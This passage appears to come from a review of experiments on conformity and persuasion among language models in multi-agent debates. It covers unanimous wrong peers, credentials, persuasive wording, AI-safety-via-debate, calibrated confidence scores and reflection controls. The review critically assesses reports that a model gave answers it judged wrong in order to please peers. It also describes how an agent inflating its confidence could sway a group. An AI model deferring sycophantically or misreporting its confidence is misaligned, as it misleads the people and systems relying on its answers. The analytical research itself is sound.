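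An experiment's setup can affect conformity more than any factor varied within it. Qwen2.5-7B lost 95.5% of its right answers to unanimous wrong peers in this experiment. Soffer and colleagues also tested it, and none of their models except the 3-billion-parameter Llama exceeded 16.9%. Their questions were different, and they counted only switches to the majority's answer. Their models also answered in a fresh conversation, with no sign of having answered before. When a model has just answered, disagreement from six people followed by the same question may serve as a hint that its answer was wrong. No experiment has isolated the cause of the difference, so a single conformity rate for a model means little without the prompt that produced it.

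### Who the peers are supposed to be

Soffer and colleagues mainly tested whether it matters who the peers are. They added a sentence to the prompt that put the model in one of two groups, and labelled each peer as belonging to the same group or the other one. The groups were AI systems and humans, the model's own family and GPT models, or "Group Blue" and "Group Green". Unanimous wrong peers persuaded the model 16.7% of the time when they were from its own group, 13.3% when they were unlabelled, and 7.6% when they were from the other group.

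The 3.4-point increase for the model's own group is small and, with 12 models, only just statistically significant. The drop for outsiders is more convincing, and it was largest for the meaningless colours, where the rate fell to 4.2%. Human peers were the exception, with a rate of 11.8%, about the same as for unlabelled peers, perhaps because models assume that unlabelled participants in a study are human.

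When a wrong majority shared the model's group and the one correct peer did not, the model followed the majority 21.4% of the time, more often than when it had no ally. In a system built from several companies' models, the agent that spots an error could easily be labelled an outsider. Written reasoning weakened these effects. It halved the rate at which the model followed unlabelled peers, to 6.7%, and left only a small gap between the rates for the model's own group (8.1%) and the other group (5.6%).

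Credentials had a larger effect than group membership. The model followed the wrong peers 19.6% of the time when the prompt described them as safety-aligned or safety-audited, and 6.2% of the time when it described them as lacking the credential. The rate reached 35.8% when only the correct peer lacked it. The prompt gave no evidence for the credential, which was irrelevant to multiple-choice questions about science or logic.

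Job titles had a smaller effect in Qu and colleagues' experiment. When peers were split, giving one of them a title such as "team leader" raised harmful flips from 15.6% to 20.6% and lowered helpful flips from 32.7% to 30.4%. Increasing the number of titled peers from one to five made models 28 to 30 points more likely to switch to the answer those peers gave. But the untitled peers always gave the opposing answer, so each added title also moved one peer to the titled side. Much of the increase may therefore be the ordinary effect of a larger majority.

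The same pattern appears with images. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes experiments by Alessandro Bellina, Giordano De Marzo and David Garcia in which models compared lines in pictures, as Asch's participants had. The models were always right alone but began to give wrong answers when told that a group had chosen the wrong line. They gave in more often to "scientists" or "judges" than to "kids" or "chatbots". A job title like "scientist" is at best indirect evidence of accuracy, and later experiments with live debates compare such titles with a stated track record.

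### Agreement that exists only in the prompt

In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) told the models they tested that several named models had already agreed, without listing individual answers. They tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are much stronger than the models in the other experiments.

The models had to find an identification code by linking three facts scattered among irrelevant log entries. Every prompt began with a wrong code, presented as a preliminary guess. In the control condition, nobody endorsed it. In a second condition, the prompt named one auditor who would check the answer, but gave no opinion from the auditor. In the remaining conditions, it named two, three or five auditors and added that they had unanimously settled on the wrong code. The researchers placed the task inside text from three benchmarks (GAIA,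 SWE-bench and Multi-Challenge), but the models didn't have to solve the benchmarks' own problems. Testing three models on 100 texts from each benchmark, with 25 combinations of auditors, took 22,500 runs.

| Model and background text | No auditor | One auditor, no opinion | Two agree on the wrong code | Five agree on the wrong code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, GAIA | 100% | 96% | 43% | 53% |
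| GPT-5.4, SWE-bench | 100% | 97% | 23% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4, Multi-Challenge | 98% | 25% | 9% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 97% | 95% | 59% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SWE-bench | 100% | 100% | 83% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Multi-Challenge | 87% | 83% | 59% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GAIA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, SWE-bench | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Multi-Challenge | 52% | 51% | 50% | 51% |

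With SWE-bench text and two auditors, GPT-5.4 gave the wrong code in 74% of runs. The control prompt contained the same code, but no model adopted it more than 2% of the time, so the claimed endorsement made it persuasive. Claude never gave in at a measurable rate, which shows that a current model can resist this kind of claim.

Shehata and Li conclude that consensus makes the model defer to the auditors, but their experiment can't establish that because no condition had a single auditor endorse the wrong code. Going from one auditor to two therefore changed both the number of auditors and whether any of them endorsed the code, and one endorsement might have been enough. Accuracy mostly rose again between two auditors and five, which also suggests that the number isn't what matters, although the mix of models named as auditors changed too. The prompt also gave the auditors the job of correcting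 the model's errors, so some of the deference could be obedience to reviewers rather than conformity with peers.

In the Multi-Challenge rows, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to 25% as soon as the prompt mentioned an auditor, yet it adopted the wrong code in only 7% of those runs, so most of its failures must have had another cause. Claude stayed at 52% because it ignored the code and the auditors in about half the runs, probably responding to the surrounding conversation instead. In the runs where it engaged with the task, it was almost always right, so its accuracy had as little room to fall as in the other two settings. Shehata and Li, however, treat the steady 52% as evidence that Claude resists pressure even when its accuracy does have room to fall.

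The auditors' names and order affected accuracy, but not consistently. With SWE-bench text, GPT-5.4 was right 29% of the time against five auditors named as GPT models and 47% against five named as Claude. With GAIA text, it was right 62% of the time against the GPT names and 43% against the Claude names. Swapping the order of two auditors changed accuracy by as much as 24 points. These effects would make such failures hard to predict in practice.

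Shehata and Li also argue that GPT-5.4 often worked out the right code and then deliberately gave the wrong one to please the group. With SWE-bench text and two auditors, a judge model gave GPT-5.4's written reasoning 3.40 out of 5 for citing the relevant facts, though only 23% of its final answers were correct. But a model can cite the relevant facts without linking them correctly, and the scores don't show whether GPT-5.4 was trying to please the group.

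### When following the majority is sensible

It is tempting to read all of this as irrational. But agents that are unsure ought to take other people's answers seriously. Suppose a model is 70% sure of its answer to a question with two options, and six peers, each right 60% of the time, all choose the other one. If the peers answered independently, the odds in favour of their answer are

(0.6/0.4)⁶ × (0.3/0.7) ≈ 4.9 to 1,

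or 83%, and the model should switch. If it had been 99% sure, its own answer would still be right with probability of about 90%. And if five of the peers had copied the sixth, the model should stay with its answer even at 70%. The prompts in these experiments generally don't reveal how accurate the peers are or whether they answered independently, so there is no single correct amount of deference.

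Models conform more on harder questions. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, each model tended to conform most on the tasks that were hardest for other models. They cite a similar finding by Zhu, Zhang, Stafford and colleagues (2025), a correlation of −0.78 between accuracy and conformity across 57 subjects in the MMLU knowledge test. Conformity was also higher when the model had been less confident in its first answer.

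Counting only questions that the model first answered correctly doesn't remove the problem, because some of those answers are lucky guesses. In the 14 combinations of model and task where Soffer and colleagues found conformity above Asch's 32%, the median accuracy without peers was 48.5%. On a four-option test, a model that either knows the answer or guesses at random would reach that score by knowing about 31% of the answers and guessing another 17% correctly. Roughly a third of its correct answers would then be guesses, which it would have no reason to keep.

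*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (Zhong, Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared how much models defer to others with how much they should under Bayes' rule. Nine models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, received one private clue and the opinions of one to three advisers. The prompt gave the reliability of each as 70% in an investment scenario, 66.7% in a medical one and 55% in a legal one. The researchers scaled the weights so that the correct weight for every piece of information was 1. The models deferred too little in the investment and medical scenarios, giving advisers weights of about 0.71 and 0.66. They deferred too much in the legal scenario, where the weight was 1.55 even though each source was only slightly better than chance.

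Zhong and colleagues interpret the last figure as something like social pressure that appears under high uncertainty. The error is tiny in practice, since a weight of 1.55 means treating an adviser who is right 55% of the time as if they were right 58% of the time. Rounding might explain it, because reporting 60% confidence where 55% is correct doubles the implied weight. Each level of reliability also appeared in only one scenario, so the legal setting could be responsible. The models chose the more probable option at least 85% of the time in every scenario, and almost always when the evidence was stronger. So when a prompt states how reliable the peers are, models use the peers' answers fairly sensibly.

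Deferring only when unsure works only if a model can tell when it is likely to be wrong. Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, points out that changing an answer is harmful exactly when the first answer was right. Any filter that uses only the model's own signals to block harmful changes must therefore detect whether the first answer was right. Hu tested how well such signals, including stated confidence and the probabilities the model assigns to its answers, separate right answers from wrong ones. Across six model families, a randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 64% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier trained on the reasons the models wrote for changing their answers did no better than chance.

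Hu also altered the models' internal activity along the direction associated with being correct. This changed how often they revised their answers, but harmful and helpful flips rose and fell together. The argument doesn't rule out filters that use outside evidence, such as a retrieved document, but it does explain why prompts that encourage independence tend to suppress good changes along with bad ones. In Hu's experiments, unanimous wrong panels caused about 2.2 times as many harmful flips as mixed panels. A sensible but uncertain agent would react in roughly the same way, because unanimity is stronger evidence if the peers are independent.

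Uncertainty doesn't explain everything, because unsupported claims also overrode evidence that models could demonstrably use. GPT-5.4 found the right code in every control run with SWE-bench text, but an unsupported claim cut its accuracy to 23%, even though the prompt still contained everything it needed. The models in Bellina's experiments likewise never misjudged the lines when they were alone.

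### What scripted peers leave out

Scripted peers don't respond to the model being tested. In a live debate, an agent with the right answer can explain it and may persuade a peer, which would break the unanimity that makes the pressure so effective. The scripted peers also mostly gave answers without reasons. Qu and colleagues suggest that this may be why correct peers helped so little, since an answer letter can make a model less sure of its own answer but doesn't show it how to solve the problem. Live peers that give reasons might have more influence than scripted ones, whether those reasons are good or are bad but persuasive.

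The experiments also measure what happens when all of a model's peers give the same wrong answer, but not how often that occurs. It was rare among Kohli's nine models, which answered separately. A false report of consensus could create the same pressure at any time, but agents in a live debate can usually read their peers' actual answers. Scripted experiments can't show whether agents would check those answers.

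A single harmful flip can change a vote only when the group is closely divided, and the scripted experiments are more reassuring about that case. When four peers were wrong and three were right, so that the model's own right answer made the sides equal, the largest models Soffer and colleagues tested adopted the wrong answer only 1.3% of the time. However, this was after a single exchange, with peers who did not try to persuade anyone.

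## Experiments on persuasive wording and expressed confidence

Most scripted peers gave answers without reasons, so they could influence a model only through their number and their labels. Real peers also choose their words and can sound sure or unsure. To study these cues, researchers usually have a language model or a person judge arguments for a true answer and a false one, and vary the style of the arguments. An agent in a debate does something similar when it reads its peers' reasons, although it has usually already chosen an answer.

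### A forceful falsehood against a calm truth

*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) used questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. One copy of a model explained the correct answer in a neutral tone. Another argued for a false answer with emotion and no hint of doubt. Asked whether sharks can get cancer, for example, it replied that they absolutely cannot, because of their unique immune system. A third copy read both answers in random order, chose one and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers tested five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and set word limits between 30 and 300.

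They call the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer the persuasion override rate. A second version of the rate gives more weight to the answers the judge is sure of:

(total confidence where the judge picks the false answer) / (total confidence on all questions).

The confidence on each question is the judge's rating divided by 5, times the probability the model assigns to its preferred answer. A rating of 4 and a probability of 0.92 give 0.8 × 0.92, or about 0.74. Suppose a judge is right on three questions, with confidence 0.5 on each, and wrong on two, with confidences 0.9 and 0.6. The plain override rate is 2/5, or 40%. The weighted rate is the confidence on the wrong answers divided by the total confidence, which is 1.5/3.0, or 50%. It is higher than the plain rate because the judge was more confident on average when it was wrong.

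For most models, the weighted rate was lowest when answers were limited to 90 to 120 words. With longer answers, it rose again for Mistral 7B but stayed fairly low for Phi-4 14B. A lower weighted rate doesn't necessarily mean the judge picked fewer false answers, since its confidence in them may only have dropped.

Agarwal and Khanna conclude that rhetorical style can override the truth, but their design can't separate style from falsehood, because the judge always saw a calm true side and a forceful false one. Without a run in which both sides were calm, we can't tell how many of the false answers the judge would have chosen anyway. It may well have chosen some of them, since they are common misconceptions. The shark answer also includes a supposed fact, so more than its tone could have persuaded the judge. Rhetorical style hardly changed the harm done by planted false passages in the MINT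 experiments, which a later section describes.

### Length, repetition and visible reasoning

In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) changed the text around an argument but kept its conclusion the same. One model tried to talk another, the target, out of its answer, either on a matter of opinion or on a multiple-choice question that the target had first answered correctly. Some of the persuaders were reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The researchers could show this thinking to the target, hide it, or replace it with something else.

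| Text added to the argument | Targets that adopted the persuader's answer |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own thinking | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's thinking about the same question | 32.4% |

Repeating the conclusion worked better than real reasoning, and padding worked almost as well. But the targets can't have ignored the content entirely, because another model's thinking made the argument less convincing than no added text. That thinking probably often pointed to a different answer.

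Zhao and colleagues also measured which parts of a message one target model, Qwen2.5-7B, attended to. In the final layer, each token of the conclusion received about 20 times as much attention as each token of the explanation. When they masked the conclusion, the model no longer changed its answer. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because masking the conclusion removed the answer the model would have had to adopt.

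Thinking before answering made the targets harder to persuade, lowering the rate of harmful flips by 3.4 points when the persuader's thinking was hidden and by 10.4 points when it was visible. Weaker models were persuaded more often, but stronger persuaders were barely more successful than weak ones. In these tests, the correct answer was always option A and the persuader always argued for option D. Reversing the two changed the rates but not the overall pattern.

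Passing an argument through another agent can weaken it. On factual questions, Qwen3-32B persuaded Hunyuan-7B in 54.2% of cases when it argued directly, but in 19.6% when Llama 3 8B relayed the argument in its own words. On matters of opinion, one relay slightly increased the rate, from 63.9% to 65.5%.

Several targets resisted better when prompted to check the logic and evidence of each message and look for unsupported claims. Zhao and colleagues warn that the same prompt can also make agents reject good corrections. Their main factual tests couldn't measure this effect, because the target started every test with the right answer.

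### The same devices on the true and the false side

A fairer test of wording uses the same device for both the truth and the falsehood. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using four detective stories and human judges. In each story, one language model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote the arguments and rebuttals of either the right or the wrong side using one of four devices: anchoring (placing information early so that it frames the rest), technical jargon, logical fallacies or extra length. Each of 369 people read one debate, but not the story behind it, and said who they thought the culprit was.

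The devices shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). People chose the first speaker's suspect 67% of the time when the first speaker used a device and 50% of the time when the second speaker did. The shift is half the difference between these two rates.

This is better evidence than Agarwal and Khanna's that presentation matters, but it probably overstates the effect of an average attempt. The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and moved none away. The estimated effects of single devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length, and none was statistically significant on its own. The longer arguments also contained an additional reason, so some of their effect may have been legitimate.

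People who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Liu and colleagues suggest that people discount a device when they notice it. But participants were asked which side was manipulated only after they gave their verdict, so they may have been quicker to call the side they had voted against biased.

The study also reports that people were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. I think this gap is weak evidence that speaking order matters, because the order was fixed within each story. The true side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the stories where it spoke first may have been easier.

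### When persuasive skill helps the truth

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Two copies of a model read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it, one right and one wrong. The judge couldn't see the story, but a program marked which of the debaters' quotes came from it. For comparison, the researchers had a single adviser argue for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

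| Help given to the judge | AI judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |

To make a model more persuasive, the researchers had it write several versions of each argument and kept the one that another model expected a judge to find most convincing. This made verdicts more accurate when two models debated, but less accurate when a single model advised the judge. In debates, the selection made both sides more persuasive, but it helped the one with the right answer more. It helped a lone adviser most when the adviser was arguing for the wrong answer, and there was no opponent to rebut it.

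The result depends on the debaters being equally skilled. Khan and colleagues rate debaters on the Elo scale from chess, where a lead of D points gives a winning chance of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)). If having the right answer is worth 100 points, the debater with the right answer wins 64% of the time against an equally skilled opponent, but only 36% against one who is 200 points more skilled. When human judges in the experiment chose wrongly after a debate, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, usually by picking poor quotes.

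Khan and colleagues say their results are limited to debates with verified evidence. Without it, a debater could invent a different story in which its answer is right, and the judge would have no way to tell that the story was invented.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found a similar advantage on a subject where people have strong opinions. Participants judged claims about COVID-19 before and after reading arguments from GPT-4o, which had reference sources to cite and could be asked questions. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% after a session with a single adviser.

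The average change with one adviser was small, but the adviser was persuasive. It switched 74.7% of the people who had started wrong when it argued for the truth, and 50.7% of those who had started right when it argued for a falsehood. Among participants with mainstream views on COVID-19, harmful flips occurred in 22.9% of adviser sessions and 8.6% of debates. For sceptical participants, the two methods produced similar patterns, and the advantage of debate wasn't statistically significant.

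### Human judges and AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people and weaker models benefit from hearing both sides. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology. About half of the human judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Their accuracy on the specific question rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but barely changed after hearing from a single adviser, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

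Part of this gain may not reflect good judgement. There were two possible answers, so a group that starts at 41% would move towards 50% even if everyone guessed the second time. The final 57.6% is only modestly better than guessing.

The AI judges' results varied a lot. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than chance, after it read evenly matched arguments for true and false answers.

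In other runs, the researchers wrote a true or false general belief into the AI judge's prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 judges given a false belief were right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. These results are hard to compare with a person changing their mind, because a model that sticks to a belief in its prompt may be following instructions. The runs without such beliefs are a better guide, and they don't support the paper's title for every model.

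Carro and colleagues also tested panels and found that a majority vote of people was right 43.1% of the time before they read the debate and 62.5% after. Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve individual accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the drop came from panels in which two of the three judges had been given the true belief, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

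### Whether anyone argues equally well for the truth

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from who defends the true answer and what the judge can check.

| Study | Case for the true answer | What else the judge has |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and Khanna | Calm, against a forceful falsehood | Its own knowledge |
| Zhao and colleagues | None | Its own earlier answer |
| Liu and colleagues | Equal, until one side gets a device | Rebuttals from both sides |
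| Khan and colleagues | Same model, equally selected for persuasiveness | Verified quotes |
| Rahman and colleagues | Same model, with sources | Citations and answers to questions |
| Carro and colleagues | Same model, same instructions | Its own knowledge |

Persuasive skill helped most when both sides had it and the judge could check quotes. It did the most harm when only the side defending the false answer argued. Carro's results with AI judges suggest that evenly matching the two sides is not enough by itself, at least when the judge is a small model with nothing to check the arguments against.

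An ordinary group of agents has no rule ensuring that a capable agent argues for the right answer. The agent with the right answer may have guessed it or may explain it badly. If every agent starts with the same wrong answer, none will argue for the right one. Khan's result is therefore a good reason to assign an opponent to every important claim and to supply evidence both sides can quote, but it gives no reason to expect that more persuasive agents will make an unstructured debate more accurate.

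### An agent's own doubt and the plausibility of its peer's answer

An agent in a debate may change its answer because it is unsure of that answer or because a peer sounds certain. Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025), in *Herd Behavior*, had GPT-4o-mini answer multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it gave to each option. They then told it that a peer had chosen one of these options and asked again. The model changed its answer 48% of the time when the peer's answer was the model's own second choice, 33% when the peer's answer was drawn at random and 29% when it was the option the model had rated least likely.

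The model changed its answer most often when it had given that answer a low probability and the peer's answer a high one. Cho and colleagues call the second probability "perceived confidence", but it measures how plausible the model found the peer's answer before hearing from the peer. The experiment therefore shows that agents give way more easily to answers they had nearly chosen themselves, which is reasonable. Because the peer never expressed any confidence, the experiment did not test whether a peer that claims to be certain is more persuasive.

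Credentials had a modest effect on average. The model changed its answer 51% of the time when the peer had a graduate degree and 46% when the peer had a high school diploma. Expertise mattered more on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, where the rate was 72% for an expert in the relevant field and 46% for an expert in another field.

In tests with several peers, adding reasons raised the flip rate on factual questions from about 21% to 30%. Showing the disagreeing peers first also made flips more common. Telling the agents to be stubborn or agreeable had almost no effect.

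Cho and colleagues then combined the features that encourage flips and tested them in groups of five agents. Peers were described as having graduate degrees, they gave reasons, and disagreeing answers came first. On questions the model was uncertain about, all five agents reached the right answer 29% of the time, compared with 16% when the researchers reversed these features and left out the reasons. The paper presents this as evidence that the right amount of herding can help. The reasons are a simpler explanation, because the agents could use them in their own reasoning. When agents reasoned step by step without seeing any peers, all five were right 23% of the time.

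### Confidence that rises on both sides

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models argue about six policy motions in 60 debates, on sides the researchers assigned. After each of three speeches, a model privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. Only one side can win, so well-calibrated estimates from the two sides should average 50%.

| Debate | After first speech | After last speech |
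|---|---|---|
| Against a different model | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Against a copy of itself | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Against a copy, with both bets public | 63.5% | 74.2% |
| Against a copy described as highly skilled | 63.9% | 70.6% |
| Against a copy, after being told its chance is 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| With a prompt to consider how the opponent could win | 67.0% | 70.1% |

In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended up giving themselves at least a 75% chance of winning. The debates in which models faced copies of themselves are especially useful, because neither side could have been the better debater. In a study Prasad and Nguyen cite, human college debaters were also overconfident, putting their chance of winning at 65% on average, but their estimates varied much more than the models' did.

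The experiment shows that a model's confidence can grow as it argues, whether or not its case is getting stronger, so confidence reported late in a debate is a poor guide to who is right. But the models were predicting a win for an assigned side and couldn't concede, and each made its last estimate before seeing the opponent's closing speech. The experiment therefore doesn't show that agents in an ordinary debate would refuse to change their answers.

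### Calibration and shared confidence scores

Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that 80% of the answers an agent gives with 80% confidence are right. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Rahman's participants scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after hearing one adviser, so in the second case they would have done better by always saying 50%.

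Poor calibration can send a group to the wrong agent. Suppose one agent is right 70% of the time but always claims to be 95% sure, and another is right 80% of the time and says so. They answer a two-option question independently and disagree. The overconfident agent is right with probability

(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.37.

A group that follows the agent with the higher score will be wrong in 63% of these disagreements. If the first agent's score is corrected to 70%, the group will follow the other agent and be right in 63% of them.

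Besides being calibrated, a useful confidence score must be higher when the agent is right than when it is wrong, and scores from different agents must mean the same thing. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every question and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help its peers tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, had agents share confidence scores in live debates between GPT-4o-mini and either Llama 3.1 70B or Phi-4. Each score was based on the agent's own estimate or on the probability of the tokens in its answer. In most versions, the researchers then corrected the score using questions with known answers. Their most reliable correction, Platt scaling, turns a raw score s into 1/(1 + e^(−(As + B))), with A and B chosen to fit how often the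 agent was right. In the prompt, they told agents to pay special attention to the scores.

The table gives accuracy with corrected self-estimates. BIGGSM and MATH are mathematics tests, BBH is a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Partner and test | Better agent alone | Debate without scores | Debate with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, BIGGSM | 62.8% | 62.1% | 65.5% |
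| Llama, BBH | 71.8% | 73.0% | 76.7% |
| Llama, MMLU | 82.0% | 78.3% | 83.1% |
| Llama, MATH | 60.0% | 69.3% | 72.5% |
| Phi, BIGGSM | 76.0% | 69.3% | 73.0% |
| Phi, BBH | 71.8% | 73.8% | 78.1% |
| Phi, MMLU | 78.2% | 80.5% | 83.4% |
| Phi, MATH | 73.0% | 75.5% | 78.4% |

Confidence scores improved debate by 2.9 to 4.8 points in every row. Some of this gain came from how the researchers chose the final answer when the two agents still disagreed. They picked one at random in debates without scores and took the more confident agent's answer in debates with them. But the scores also improved the agents' own final answers. Llama's accuracy on MMLU after debating was 76.7% without scores and 83.1% with them. The main comparisons don't include simply taking the more confident answer before any debate, which would take less computation and might produce much of the same improvement.

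Raw scores were less dependable. With Phi on MMLU, uncorrected token probabilities gave an accuracy of 80.1%, no better than debating without scores, while correcting them with Platt scaling raised it to 83.5%. Lin and Hooi also examined cases in which only one of two agents was right and their scores differed. The right agent had the higher raw score in 60.8% of these cases before the debate, but in only 27.3% after one round. With corrected scores, the share fell from 66.8% to 57.5%. The disagreements that survive a round are probably harder than average, but trusting the raw scores would still have misled an agent in most of them. Correction mattered less for the agents' own estimates, which gave an accuracy of 82.9% on the same test without it.

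A score that works in one role may not work in another. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) studied debates between an agent that builds an answer and one that audits it. They used token probabilities to separate reasoning with critical failures from reasoning without them. When one example of each was picked at random, the probabilities ranked the two correctly 80% of the time for the builder and 63% for the auditor.

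Greater confidence doesn't guarantee that a correct agent will prevail. On Carro's three-judge panels, copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate without having to agree. Judges who were alone in holding the right answer reported an average confidence of 81.5, compared with 78.7 for judges who were alone in holding a wrong one. The correct judges still dropped their answer more often, 29.3% of the time against 21.1%, though this difference could be due to chance. On seven-judge panels that drew on five different models, minority judges dropped right answers less often than wrong ones, 11.1% of the time against 27.8%.

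All of Lin and Hooi's agents were trying to answer correctly. A correction fitted to honest agents would not expose an agent that always reports 95% confidence. Prompting the other agents to pay attention to confidence scores would then give that agent extra influence. Training agents to express and use calibrated confidence, which a later section covers, could make honest scores more informative, but a group would still need to check each agent's scores against its past accuracy.

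## Live debates compared with agents who answer again alone

An agent in a live debate reads its peers' answers and also gets another attempt at the question. Either could change its answer, so a change after debate doesn't prove that a peer caused it. Researchers separate the two effects with a reflection control, in which the same agents answer the same number of times without seeing their peers' answers.

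Comparing debate with agents who answer again alone, rather than with a single answer, can reverse the conclusion that debate helps. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B debate arithmetic word problems with unusually large numbers. The group's vote after debate was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 25.6% for a single copy answering once. Ten copies that made the same number of attempts alone reached 61.0%, and copies that read reasoning about unrelated problems between attempts did best, at 63.2%.

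### How often answers change without peers

Hao and colleagues measured this with five GPT-4o agents and questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. They took 1,040 questions on which the agents had disagreed and had every agent answer again under three conditions, starting each time from its same first answer. Of the first answers, 36.9% were right.

| What the agent saw | Answers changed | Answers right afterwards |
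|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 37.0% | 42.2% |
| Peers' answers | 46.9% | 44.5% |
| Peers' answers and reasons | 50.6% | 45.9% |

When agents answered again alone, with no new information, they changed more than a third of their answers, which produced 5.3 of the 9.0 points of improvement. The share of changed answers is this high partly because the researchers chose questions that had divided the agents, and it also depends on how the request is worded. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider.

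Models differ even more in how often they change their answers when they answer again alone. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. When Qwen3-Plus could see its peers' answers, it changed only 47.8%. Seeing them seems to have made its answers more stable, but without the solo control, the 47.8% would look like heavy peer influence.

To isolate peer influence, Hao and colleagues looked only at GPT-4o agents that had kept their answer when they answered again alone. Of these, 29.3% switched to a peer's answer after seeing the peers' choices. There were 349 helpful switches, 295 harmful ones and 316 between wrong answers. The 29.3% may be slightly too high as a measure of influence, because an agent that kept its answer once might have changed it on another try alone and landed on a peer's answer by chance.

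Among these stable agents, correct peers had more influence than wrong ones, the opposite of what Qu's group concluded from scripted peers. After adjusting for how many peers supported each agent's first answer, Hao and colleagues found that 33.1% of wrong agents with at least one correct peer switched to the correct answer, while 24.4% of correct agents switched to a wrong one. The main obstacle to correcting wrong agents was that 49.2% of them had no correct peer to follow.

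### Whether debate beats a second attempt

Better individual answers don't necessarily produce a better group answer. Hao's groups were equally accurate after debate and after reflection, but debate used 57% more tokens. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that debate was usually worse. They tested ten copies of each of three models on GSM-Hard's arithmetic problems and on MMLU-Hard, which covers subjects such as college physics, formal logic and accounting.

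| Model and test | After debate | After answering alone | After reading unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM-Hard | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B, GSM-Hard | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Hard | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B, MMLU-Hard | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |

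Debate never beat agents working alone, and it used more than twice as many tokens. The differences for Llama could be due to chance, and every row except the first comes from only 100 questions.

Ministral's collapse on GSM-Hard probably came more from the 350-token limit on each answer than from persuasion. With the same limit on MMLU-Hard, Ministral wrote longer answers after reading its peers' answers, and 82.2% of those answers were cut off and unreadable. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens largely fixed this. Ministral agents then adopted the group's most common answer 80.5% of the time, compared with an apparent 19.5% under the short limit. The highest rate in the main experiments was 85.5%, for Qwen on MMLU-Hard. Bertalanič and Fortuna call adopting the most common answer sycophancy, but that answer is often right, and the rate doesn't measure how many agents would have reached it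 alone.

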